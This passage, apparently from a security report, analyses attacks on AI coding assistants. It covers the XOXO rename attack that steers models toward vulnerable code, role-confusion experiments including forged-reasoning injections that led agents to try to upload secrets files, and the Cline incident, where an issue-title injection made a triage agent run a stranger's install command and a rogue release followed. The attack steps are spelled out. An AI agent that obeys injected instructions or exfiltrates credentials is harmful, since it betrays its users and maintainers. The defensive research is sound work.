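Thornton got his highest detection rate, 96.9%, by giving models the findings of static analysis tools and asking them to verify each one. The test was favourable because he had built the benchmark from vulnerabilities that such tools could detect. Even with the findings, the models caught fewer than half of the cases they had missed without them. A scanner that uses this method has to take the findings directly from the tool, because comments containing invented tool reports were among the most persuasive in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's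 study.

Behavioural analysis runs the program in isolation and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. Reassuring text does not affect that record, but running hostile code has its own risks, which a later section covers. The test also has to trigger the malicious part. Tom's Hardware reports that more of the Hades malware now waits until a program imports the package, so a scanner that monitors only the installation would miss it.

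## Harmless-looking code changes that lead assistants to write vulnerable code

*XOXO* describes an attack in which the attacker renames something in a shared project without changing how the program works, and a colleague's coding assistant then writes less secure code. The name stands for Cross-Origin Context Poisoning, where "cross-origin" refers to the assistant combining code from several authors in one prompt. Unlike prompt injection, the attack adds no instruction to that prompt. It also doesn't rely on misleading comments, which a malware scanner can strip before it analyses a script.

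### How other people's code enters the prompt

When a developer asks for a new function, the assistant adds related code from the project to the request so that the model's output fits the project. *XOXO* surveyed seven assistants and intercepted network traffic from some of them to see what they sent to the model. All seven added code from the file the developer was editing. Six also took code from other files, and two, GitHub Copilot and Cody, took it from other projects. None let the developer see, limit or log the added code.

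### Two functions that differ only in their names

These two Python functions do the same thing:

```python
def price_with_tax(price):
    return price * 1.2

def enlarged_width(pixels):
    return pixels * 1.2
```

Python's compiler uses the names inside a function only to work out which value each one refers to, so it produces the same instructions for two functions that differ only in their names. A developer could replace one function's names with the other's, and the program would behave as before as long as they also updated every reference to the function.

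A language model, though, also uses the names to predict what comes next. If the developer now asks for a function that displays the result, a model may round to two decimal places after the first version, because the number looks like money, and to a whole number of pixels after the second. Using names this way is usually helpful, since programmers choose them to explain what code is for.

Models can misread code when the names in it are misleading. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaced informative names with neutral placeholders or with names from unrelated code. Models generally did worse in both cases, and their answers often followed the misleading names instead of the code. The paper tested old models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

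The renames in *XOXO* often use names with no obvious connection to security, so the attacker has to find these names by trial and error.

### The attacker's position

The attacker in *XOXO* is a contributor who can commit code to the project, such as a malicious employee. They guess which feature a colleague will write next, perhaps from a list of planned work, and which existing code the assistant will add to the prompt. They set up the same assistant on their own machine and try renames until one leads the assistant to write flawed code. Once they commit that change, the colleague receives it with the next update.

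The search treats the model as a black box. It first tries single renames and, where the service returns token probabilities, records the model's confidence in its output. If no single rename works, it combines those that lowered confidence most. Two such changes together usually lower confidence further than either does alone. Using the probabilities to guide the search raised success rates by at most 8.79 percentage points over an unguided search, so hiding them would be a weak defence.

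### The Copilot demonstration

The researchers tested the attack on GitHub Copilot with a small web application. When a developer asked for a search page with the project's original code in place, Copilot kept the visitor's search text separate from the database command, as in the parameterised queries described earlier. After the researchers dropped one word from the name of a setting in the same file, the same request produced code that pasted the search text directly into the command, which allows SQL injection.

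Copilot wrote the vulnerable version consistently across several sessions, even when the setting was in a different file. Its filter for insecure suggestions did not block the code. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub, and their later tests suggest that GitHub has fixed this case. The demonstration shows that the attack can work in a real product, but it covers only one rename and one task.

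### Buggy code and exploitable code

For the larger experiment, the researchers simulated an assistant. Each prompt contained a programming problem, three solved problems chosen at random from the same set, and instructions to follow the solved problems' naming and style and to reuse their functions where possible. The attack could change only names in the solved problems.

The attack counted as injecting a bug if it made the model's code fail at least one ordinary test, and as injecting a vulnerability if the resulting code passed every functional test but failed a security test. Both success rates count only problems that the model had solved correctly without the attack.

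In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote a function for differentiating polynomials that gave the wrong answer only for constants. An attacker would have no obvious way to exploit this bug.

GPT-4.1 introduced one vulnerability when writing a function that should redirect visitors only to addresses within a given domain. Its original code accepted `example.com` itself or anything ending in `.example.com`. After the researchers renamed a parameter in an unrelated function that saves temporary files, the new code left out the dot, so it accepted anything ending in `example.com`. An attacker could register a longer domain with that ending and have the site redirect people there.

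The table shows the share of correct answers that the attack turned into flawed ones. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test for bugs, and CWEval tests for vulnerabilities. Claude's rates come from the unguided search.

| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.00% | 98.42% | 40.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.82% | 40.69% | 50.00% |
| Codestral 22B | 78.70% | 99.36% | 62.58% |
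| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.73% | 99.89% | 66.67% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.69% | 96.41% | 63.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.11% | 99.88% | 54.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.03% | 84.53% | 55.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.63% | 75.37% | 27.69% |

The headline success rate of 73.20% averages all three sets. For security, the more relevant figure is the average of 52.26% for vulnerabilities, with a maximum of 66.67%. The average for bugs is 83.67%. (The rates in the table give slightly higher averages, 52.5% and 84.2%.)

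The vulnerability rates are based on very few tasks. The models' scores without an attack are all multiples of 4%, which implies a set of 25 tasks, and each model solved about 9 to 13 of them securely. Claude's 40% vulnerability rate would then be 4 tasks out of 10.

A vulnerability attack took roughly 3,000 to 6,000 queries on average, so the rates measure how often a patient attacker can find a harmful rename. They are weak evidence of the risk from an ordinary rename. The attacker must also predict the victim's prompt fairly well, and the researchers don't claim that a rename found for one prompt will always work for another.

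The attacks produced 17 types of vulnerability. In all three cases the researchers examined closely, the model left out a protection instead of adding suspicious code, which makes the flaw easy to miss in review.

### Misleading comments and insecure examples

*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they change code, the written request or comments. *XOXO* changes only code, except that it also updates renamed identifiers where comments mention them. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, June 2026) mostly concerns comments and other text that openly favours insecure code.

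It ran 2,800 trials on four models, divided equally among four kinds of prompt. One was neutral. The others contained a direct instruction to write insecure code, a hint such as a remark that the code was only a quick prototype, or an insecure example to imitate. On average, 3.5% of the results were vulnerable with neutral prompts and 37.4% with the other three. Direct instructions led to vulnerable code most often, at 55.0%, followed by insecure examples at 31.4% and hints at 17.5%.

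Del Orbe and colleagues include variable names among the things an attacker might change, but none of their four conditions tests renaming by itself, so their study can't confirm the *XOXO* result. Its figures also appear inconsistent. For GPT-4, the overall rate with hostile prompts is 40.0%, but the rates by technique average 33.3% and the rates by type of vulnerability average 26.4%. With equal numbers of trials in each group, the three should match.

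The study also proposes a detector with two layers. The first runs before the model writes anything and looks for signs of manipulation, including suspicious wording such as "must use" or appeals to backward compatibility. The second checks the finished code. Together they caught 89.1% of the attacks in a test set of 560 examples, with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

Those figures show that the detector can recognise this study's own kinds of attack when older models write the code. The models were CodeT5+, CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, in versions available in December 2024. The test examples came from the same experiment as the ones used to tune the detector, and no attacker tried to evade it. With at most 560 harmless examples, the 0.3% rate must come from a single false alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher. The wording checks would also miss a renamed variable.

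### Evidence from newer models

Neither experiment appears to have been repeated directly on models released in 2026. Several related studies suggest that newer models still respond to surrounding code, but none shows how often an *XOXO* attack would succeed against them.

The most similar test of harmless changes is *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). It made random edits that preserve behaviour to the code of real software projects, then had coding agents fix 54 known problems in those projects. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each in two harnesses. The share of problems they fixed fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 set-ups. Because the edits were random, an attacker who searched for the most damaging ones could presumably cause a larger drop. The study measured whether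 the fixes worked, not whether they were secure.

Sensitivity to variable names varies widely between models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested how well models predict the output of short programs. Renaming the variables cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.24% to about 76.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro still scored 98.37%. Both models date from late 2025, and predicting output is a different task from writing code.

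*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on security. The study gave agents using current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average with the insecure code. A reviewer could in principle find and fix that insecure code, whereas the renamed code in an *XOXO* attack has no flaw to find.

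The most similar newer test of misleading documentation found little effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted project guidance that discouraged safety checks in tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, which could be chance, since each agent attempted each of the 36 tasks only once per condition. This gives some reason to doubt that the high rates from June still apply, though a guidance file differs from a comment right next to the code.

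### Why filters miss a rename

A filter for prompt injection looks for text meant to direct the model, but an *XOXO* attack contains only ordinary code with ordinary names. The researchers took the replacement names from real Python projects, and the vulnerability attacks changed one to three names on average. A filter strict enough to block such changes would also block a lot of normal code maintenance.

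Training is not an easy fix either. *XOXO* retrained three small defect-detection models on examples of the attack, which still succeeded in at least 87% of cases. It did not test retraining on models that write code. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) argues that extra training data and better prompts can't remove a model's dependence on names, because the model learns a separate representation for each token. It proposes a different model design that treats interchangeable names alike.

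### Normalising names and limiting context

An assistant could replace every name with a neutral label such as `var1` before sending code to the model. This would remove any names the attacker chose, but also the information that ordinary names carry. *XOXO* predicts a significant loss of quality, and the results from Shen and colleagues support this, at least for older models. The assistant would also have to restore the real names afterwards so that the new code could call existing functions. Neutral labels would not stop other harmless-looking changes, such as reordering independent statements.

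Limiting context by origin is more practical when the assistant takes code from other projects or outside dependencies. It helps less against the attacker in *XOXO*, who is a team member. Version control records who wrote each line, so an assistant could leave out a particular person's code, but nobody knows in advance whose code to leave out. Excluding all colleagues' code would remove most of the useful context. The assistant could instead process each author's code separately, but the researchers think this would require a much better understanding of how models use their input. A log of what the assistant sent would at least help people investigate an attack afterwards.

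### Testing the generated code

Testing seems the best of these options because it doesn't depend on finding the cause of a vulnerability. A missing check is equally dangerous whether it came from a rename, an insecure example or the model's own mistake.

The tests have to cover security, though, because every successful vulnerability attack in *XOXO* passed all the functional tests by definition. Santos de Moura and colleagues saw a similar gap. In every condition, between 80% and 92% of their agents' results passed the projects' own tests, but in about one in seven comparisons between runs with and without the planted file, only one of the two results was secure.

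A useful test runs the attack that the missing check would have stopped. For the redirect function, the test would use an address that ends in the right letters but belongs to another domain. Tools that analyse code without running it can often detect search text pasted into a database command, but they would probably overlook the missing dot because they have no information about which addresses the function should accept.

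Asking an agent to review its own work may also help. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. The review may be less reliable if it includes the same poisoned context.

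## Why models mistake outside text for instructions: the role confusion experiments

Unlike the XOXO attack, which makes a model write worse code without giving it any instructions, prompt injection gives the model an instruction to follow. The harness usually labels the surrounding text as tool output, so it isn't obvious why a model would obey. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ye and colleagues attribute this to role confusion. They argue that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when that conflicts with the role tag.

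### Two ways to resist an injection

Suppose an agent opens a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. The model might ignore the command because it recognises the page as outside data, which carries no authority. Ye and colleagues call this role perception. Or it might refuse because it learned in training that requests for password files are usually attacks, which they call attack memorisation.

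A model that correctly perceives where text comes from behaves the same as one that relies on known attacks until the attacker tries something unfamiliar. If a page asks the agent to change a delivery address, the first model should ignore the request, while the second may have no known attack to compare it with.

Behaviour alone can't show which of the two a model is using. A model that obeys a web page may have mistaken the page for the user, or it may have identified the page correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore looked at the model's internal activations, the numbers that represent each token as it passes through the layers.

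### How a role probe works

A role probe is a simple classifier that estimates, from a token's activations, which role tag surrounds the token. Real conversations make poor training data for it. Text in user tags also tends to read like questions and requests, so a classifier might learn to recognise questions instead of tags. Ye and colleagues avoided this as follows:

1. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from large text collections, avoiding conversations.
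2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy in the tags for a different role: system, user, the model's reasoning, the assistant's answer or tool output.
3. They ran the model on every copy and recorded the activations for the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the role from the activations.

The five copies contain the same words, so the classifier can only learn how the tags affect the activations. Random filler text keeps it from relying on a passage's position instead.

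If h is the activation vector of a token t, the token's Userness is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role:

Userness(t) = P(user | h)

Toolness and CoTness are the equivalent scores for tool output and for the model's reasoning, or chain of thought. A passage's score is the average over its tokens. A Userness of 90% means that the classifier rates the activations as much like those of text in user tags, not that the model is 90% sure the user wrote the passage.

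The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations, which were not in the probes' training data. In a correctly tagged chat about growing tomatoes, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, had an average CoTness of 85%. The user's text averaged 3% and the assistant's answers 5%.

### When tags and style disagree

The reasoning in the tomato chat still scored 83% for CoTness after the researchers removed every tag the probe could have detected. When they put the whole chat in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness. The style of the text affected the activations in much the same way as a tag, but more strongly.

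A similar test on 200 conversations more closely resembles prompt injection. The researchers measured user-written text, first in user tags and then in tool tags.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

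Userness fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points in the third column. If tags alone determined it, it would have fallen to about zero. The tags had some effect, but far too little to mark the text as outside data.

Like style, the position of text is a cue to its role. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe classified text near the start of the input as system text whether or not it had system tags. A correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens further in had a system score of about 5%. This may help explain why models sometimes give system instructions less priority than they should.

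### Text that imitates the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they usually act on its conclusions without rechecking them. Outside text that a model mistakes for its own reasoning should therefore be especially persuasive. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery, in which a second model wrote passages that imitated the target model's reasoning and justified a harmful request.

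In the agent experiment, a model with access to a command shell had to summarise a Wikipedia page. The researchers hid in the page a command to find a file of secrets and upload it to a remote server. They ran 100 attempts with the command alone and 100 that added the imitation reasoning. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. With the imitation reasoning, success rose to 56–70%, depending on the model. In the paper's printed transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

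The main text defines success as uploading the file, but according to the appendix, a judge model counted any attempt to upload it, even if the upload failed. The rates therefore measure how often the agent obeyed and may overstate how often the theft succeeded.

The injected command also looked less like user text here than the 200-conversation test would suggest. Its average Userness was 51%, with a Toolness of 33%, while the imitation reasoning had a CoTness of 84%. Tool tags seem to matter more for a single command inside a long web page than for an entire conversation.

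The researchers also tried the attack in ordinary chats, using 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models. The models complied with at most 4% of requests without the imitation and about 60% on average with it. Compliance with the imitation ranged from 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models and exceeded 80% for each of the other three. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since plainly absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

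### What the style ablation shows

An ablation removes one part of something to find out what depends on it. Here, the researchers had the second model rewrite each imitation in ordinary language while keeping its argument. Average success in the chat tests fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell for all six models. Replacing just one common two-word phrase cut it by 19 percentage points. (The appendix attributes that last figure to gpt-oss-20b alone, but the starting rate of 61% matches the six-model average and not that model's own rate of over 80%.)

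The researchers changed the wording and the models' behaviour changed with it, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. The drop is probably not due to the argument becoming weaker, since the absurd arguments worked so well.

The ablation doesn't show why the wording matters, though. Rewriting the passages also lowered their average CoTness in gpt-oss-20b from 79% to 29%, which fits the theory that the model had mistaken them for its own reasoning. But rewriting changes many features of a text at once, and some phrasings might make a model comply for another reason and also happen to raise CoTness.

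### Does measured confusion predict success?

For ordinary injections, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it. They wrote 212 templates, many of which presented the command as coming from a particular source, such as the user or a tool. They ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and measured the Userness of the command alone. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest.

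Templates that claimed to quote the user might simply have been better attacks, so the researchers also fitted a model that accounts for the claimed source. If p is the chance of success and U is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01U + c

where c is 0.84 for templates that claimed the user as the source, −0.64 for those that claimed a tool, and 0 for those that claimed the assistant. A rise of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. An attack that had a 10% chance of success would then have a chance of about 17%. Userness therefore predicted success even among templates that claimed the same source.

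The corresponding chat result looks stronger but is harder to interpret. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. Those attempts included both the original imitations and the rewritten versions, so CoTness may mostly have separated the originals from the rewrites. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses, repeated parts of the study on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions. He reproduced the direction of the main results, but the probe was no longer predictive when he compared only passages in the same style.

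### Is role confusion the cause?

Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show that someone is ill, though cooling it won't cure them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shows that something similar can happen in a related problem, how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions. The study added vectors to the model's activations to try to change its behaviour, a technique known as steering. One vector raised the study's main behavioural score from 0.132 to 0.530, but the vector that best separated the two kinds of case raised it only to 0.156. A vector that is good for telling cases apart may therefore have little influence on what the model does.

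Mogford steered gpt-oss-20b along the probe's reasoning direction, leaving the text unchanged. Attack success barely moved, but it also barely moved when he used a direction built specifically to change compliance, so the method was probably too weak to detect an effect. He then replaced the activations of the imitation reasoning with those of the rewritten version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Neither test could show whether role confusion caused the attacks to succeed.

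Ye, who comments online as charlescye, replied that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the model's sense of role and don't control it. He conceded that the chat experiment leaves more room for other explanations. His causal argument rests on the 1,000 agent attempts. Compliance comes after the measurement, so it can't have caused the high Userness. Any hidden common cause would have to vary with the true role tags, respond to false claims about the source, and affect compliance. In his view, anything that meets all three conditions is the model's sense of role or part of it.

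That argument works only if the templates affect compliance solely by changing which role the model assigns to the command. A template could also make the command look like quoted material, or like something to act on immediately. Ye could count those impressions as parts of the user role, but the claim would then depend partly on how that role is defined.

More direct evidence comes from *Steering Role Confusion*, a follow-up by participants in a July 2026 research programme. They averaged gpt-oss-20b's activations for the same command when the text before it named the user and when it named a tool, then used the difference as a steering vector. They ran 50 attempts at each steering strength. Adding the vector to commands attributed to a tool raised attack success from nearly 0% to nearly 80% as its strength increased, while random vectors did not have this effect. Subtracting it from commands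 attributed to the user reduced success to almost zero.

This is the best evidence so far that something inside the model links the apparent speaker to obedience. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the speaker, because the model is also more likely to obey the command in one of the two settings. The vector may therefore carry a signal to act as well as a signal that the user is talking. The team did not test imitation reasoning.

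The link between the role signal and obeying injections may also differ between models. In *CounterSteer* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft looked for internal directions that would suppress prompt injection in five open models. He reports that the role signal was causally connected to obeying injections in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. The role direction helped suppress injections in gpt-oss-20b, while for Qwen3-30B he chose a direction based only on whether the model obeyed. Yet Qwen3-30B had shown the same pattern of Userness under tool tags as the other models in the table above. A model can apparently represent tool output as user text without that representation determining its behavior.

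### Open, closed and newer models

Every result that uses a probe comes from open models, because probing requires access to the models' activations. Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The 1,000-attempt experiment, Mogford's replication and the July steering test all used gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues note in their plain-language account that this model separates the roles unusually clearly, so it may be a favourable case for the method.

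The behavioural results include closed models. Four of the six models in the style ablation were o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5, so it is fair to conclude that style also affected closed models in 2025. The idea that role confusion was the reason in those models is an inference from the open ones.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model, they measured how well the probe's system score separated the two with AUROC. This is the chance that a random injection scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen, AUROC was 0.822 for successful injections and 0.631 for failed ones. For Gemma, it was 0.802 and 0.757.

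Successful attacks looked more like privileged text in both models, as the theory predicts, though the difference in Gemma was small. Another method, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the original task, did better on the successful attacks, scoring 0.949 for Qwen and 0.887 for Gemma. The test also put the outside text inside the user's message, so it provides little evidence about whether tool tags work. Both researchers work for Operant AI, a security company.

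Newer closed models seem to resist CoT Forgery better, and Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the leading ones could mostly defend against it. They believe these models do this by discounting text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, which would mean the models still identify the source of text by its style. This impression comes from the models' behaviour, not from probes.

A warning did not have the same effect on older models. In the discussion below Ye's *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, a co-author described adding an instruction to watch for fake reasoning. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b, and fell from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to spot the attack. Another participant objected that all three were less capable than the models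 known to notice tampering. None of these studies measured role confusion in the leading closed models of late 2026.

### What the theory predicts about defences

If models resist injections mainly by recognising known attacks, they should do well on familiar tests and poorly against someone who keeps trying new wording. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study that fits this prediction, in which human attackers reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. This doesn't prove that the models rely mainly on memorisation, because a persistent attacker could also find the rare text that fools a model with fairly good role perception.

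The studies described here did not directly test whether role perception would generalise better than training on known attacks. A direct test would train one version of a model on known attacks and another to tell sources apart, then try both on kinds of attack that neither had seen. The prediction is reasonable, but so far it is supported mostly by argument.

Memorisation also has drawbacks. A model that treats every upload request as suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user's requests. One that discounts text resembling its reasoning may also discount its real reasoning. Ye and colleagues worry that the written reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

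Unforgeable tags don't prevent role confusion by themselves. AI companies already insert role tags in a form that outsiders can't type, and the experiments used the models' real tags. A commenter on Ye's post argued that training must include many examples where the style and the tag disagree, because otherwise the model can keep relying on style. Role probes could help evaluate such training by showing whether the model still represents outside text as user text, which a low attack rate on a fixed test can't show.

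A model that always identified the source of text correctly could still make mistakes about which instructions to follow. Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 cases in which a probe detected that Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to protect against it. Russinovich distinguishes another difficult case, in which the user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document. Coding agents follow such instructions whenever they set up a project from its README. An outsider wrote the document, but the agent would fail the task if it ignored the instructions.

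Role confusion also poorly explains attacks that use comments as false evidence to mislead AI scanners, since these attacks can work even if the model correctly identifies who wrote the comment.

A model can also resist injections by checking whether a command is necessary for the user's task, a defence that fits neither of Ye and colleagues' categories. For example, a model asked to summarise a web page could refuse to upload a password file because a summary doesn't require it. This check could work against an unfamiliar attack even if the model was mistaken about who had written the command. It would help less when the attacker's request resembles part of the task, such as an extra installation step in a README.

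## The Cline compromise: an issue title read as an order

In January 2026 someone opened a bug report for Cline, an open-source coding agent. The title included a request to install something first, and an AI agent that could run commands read it. Three weeks later, on 17 February, an unauthorised version of Cline appeared on npm. The evidence that the bug report led to this release is strong but incomplete.

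In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the weakness that made this possible. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gave Cline's own account a week after the release.

### An AI agent that sorts bug reports

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) on most public projects. Someone then has to triage it by reading it, labeling it and perhaps replying. Popular projects receive many issues, and Daelman's *PromptPwnd* lists triage among the jobs that maintainers now give to AI agents.

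These agents often run in a project's continuous integration (CI) system, which automatically builds and tests the software whenever something changes. GitHub's CI system is GitHub Actions, and its automated jobs are called workflows. Many projects also publish releases through CI, so the system that reads strangers' bug reports may also hold the credentials for shipping software to users.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that started Claude Opus 4.5 whenever someone opened an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt and gave the model tools including a command shell. By default, the Claude component for GitHub Actions starts only for people who have permission to change the project, but Cline set it to start for anyone. Daelman had warned that month that this setting was "extremely dangerous".

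### From the title to the release

Khan described an attack in five steps:

1. A stranger opens an issue whose title tells the model to install something before it continues.
2. The model runs the installation, which executes the stranger's code inside the triage workflow.
3. That code tampers with the cache, a store of files that workflows keep to avoid downloading them again.
4. A second workflow, which publishes a test version of Cline every night, loads the altered files. The stranger's code now runs there and copies the publishing credentials.
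5. The stranger publishes a release under Cline's name.

The triage workflow could read Cline's code and edit issues, but not change the code or publish anything. A maintainer who checked only those permissions might have thought the workflow was fairly safe. The attack got around those permissions through the cache, which both workflows used.

The npm token for nightly test versions could also publish regular ones, because this kind of token covers a whole package and Cline published both under the same package name.

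Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the command in every attempt. He reported the problem privately on 1 January and got no useful reply for more than five weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub and by email, and tries again on 8 and 18 January and 7 February |
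| 28 January (UTC) | A stranger opens an issue with a hostile title on Cline's real project |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflow fails in unusual ways |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan forwards this to Cline |
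| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific | Someone publishes Cline 2.3.0 with an old npm token |
| 17 February, 11:23 am | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 am | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns users off it |

Cline's reply of 11 February was wrong. When Cline replaced its credentials, it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that staff had checked the organisation's npm management page, which listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed one.

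### Which links are confirmed

Cline confirms that its triage workflow had the weakness and that an unauthorised person used the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0. Rizwan describes the steps in between as things an attacker could do, but does not say that this attacker did them.

Most of the evidence for those steps comes from two outsiders. Michael Bargury explains in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) that he recovered the hostile issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The stranger had closed it after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". Khan found that the failures in the nightly workflow a few days later matched a trace left by a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. The anonymous email of 10 February is also consistent with these steps, since the npm token was in fact still active.

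The issue appeared 12 days before Khan published his findings, but Bargury says the stranger copied the method from Khan's test project, which Khan confirmed had been public. Khan first wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had come in through the triage workflow. He was firmer after the release, and Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him as saying that someone had found his test and used it to attack Cline directly.

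It is less certain that one person did everything. Bargury attributes the whole attack, with high confidence, to the account that opened the issue. But a draft of his report, visible in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), lists as an open question whether that account published 2.3.0 or a third party had obtained the stolen token. Khan's scenario is the most likely explanation, but The Hacker News (2026) overstates the evidence by calling it "exactly what happened", because none of these sources includes a record of the token leaving Cline's systems.

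### What version 2.3.0 installed

The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), lists one addition to the package, a script that runs during installation and installs OpenClaw, the AI assistant mentioned earlier with ClawHub. Cline's own program file was unchanged from version 2.2.3. The code editor extensions, which far more people use, were unaffected. The advisory rates the severity low.

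Security companies disagreed about how much harm this could do. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, argues that OpenClaw is dangerous to plant on a machine because it can run commands and has a background service that survives restarts. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, points out that the release neither installed nor started that service. Plate's reading fits the script better. Most victims probably ended up with an unwanted program that sat idle, and Plate thinks the incident looks more like a prank than a serious attack.

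The low rating reflects only what this release did. An installation script runs with the user's privileges, so whoever held the token could just as easily have published a script that stole developers' passwords.

### What the figure of 4,000 counts

Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, reports that version 2.3.0 had about 4,000 downloads before Cline deprecated it. Other accounts describe this figure differently. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which takes its title from a company's blog post, refers to machines in the title, installations in the summary and downloads in the passage it quotes.

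The figure includes automated downloads by mirrors and scanners, as do the counts for invented package names. An old post on the npm registry's blog, *numeric precision matters*, also lists build servers. One developer's machine may account for several downloads, or for none if it installs from a company's own copy of the registry.

The figure of 4,000 is also about what Cline's ordinary traffic would produce. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of all versions in the 30 days to 17 February, or roughly 4,650 every eight hours. Some real installations certainly happened, because Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News. Rizwan gives no count of affected users. The number of affected machines was probably well below 4,000.

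### The model's mistake and the permissions around it

Claude mistakenly treated a stranger's issue title as part of its instructions. The role confusion experiments suggest why models do this, but Cline's workflow made the mistake easier by putting the title in the same message as the maintainers' instructions. Even a model that always respected role tags could not have used them to tell the two apart. Separating them would not have been enough, though. Daelman found that an attacker could almost always steal a privileged GitHub token from workflows open to anyone, even when Claude fetched the hostile text itself with a tool.

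The mistake was damaging because of choices people made about the workflow. Rizwan accepts this and compares giving a model a shell in such a setting to giving one to every GitHub user.

The same kind of vulnerability can exist without a model, as an attack campaign in September 2026 showed. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes how someone posted at least 83 issues, comments and proposed changes with hidden commands to 61 public projects. The commands ran only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code. The security company Radware found evidence of that in two cases. In those workflows, ordinary software treated submitted text as a command, as Claude did at Cline, and would have done so every time.

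### Where the chain could have broken

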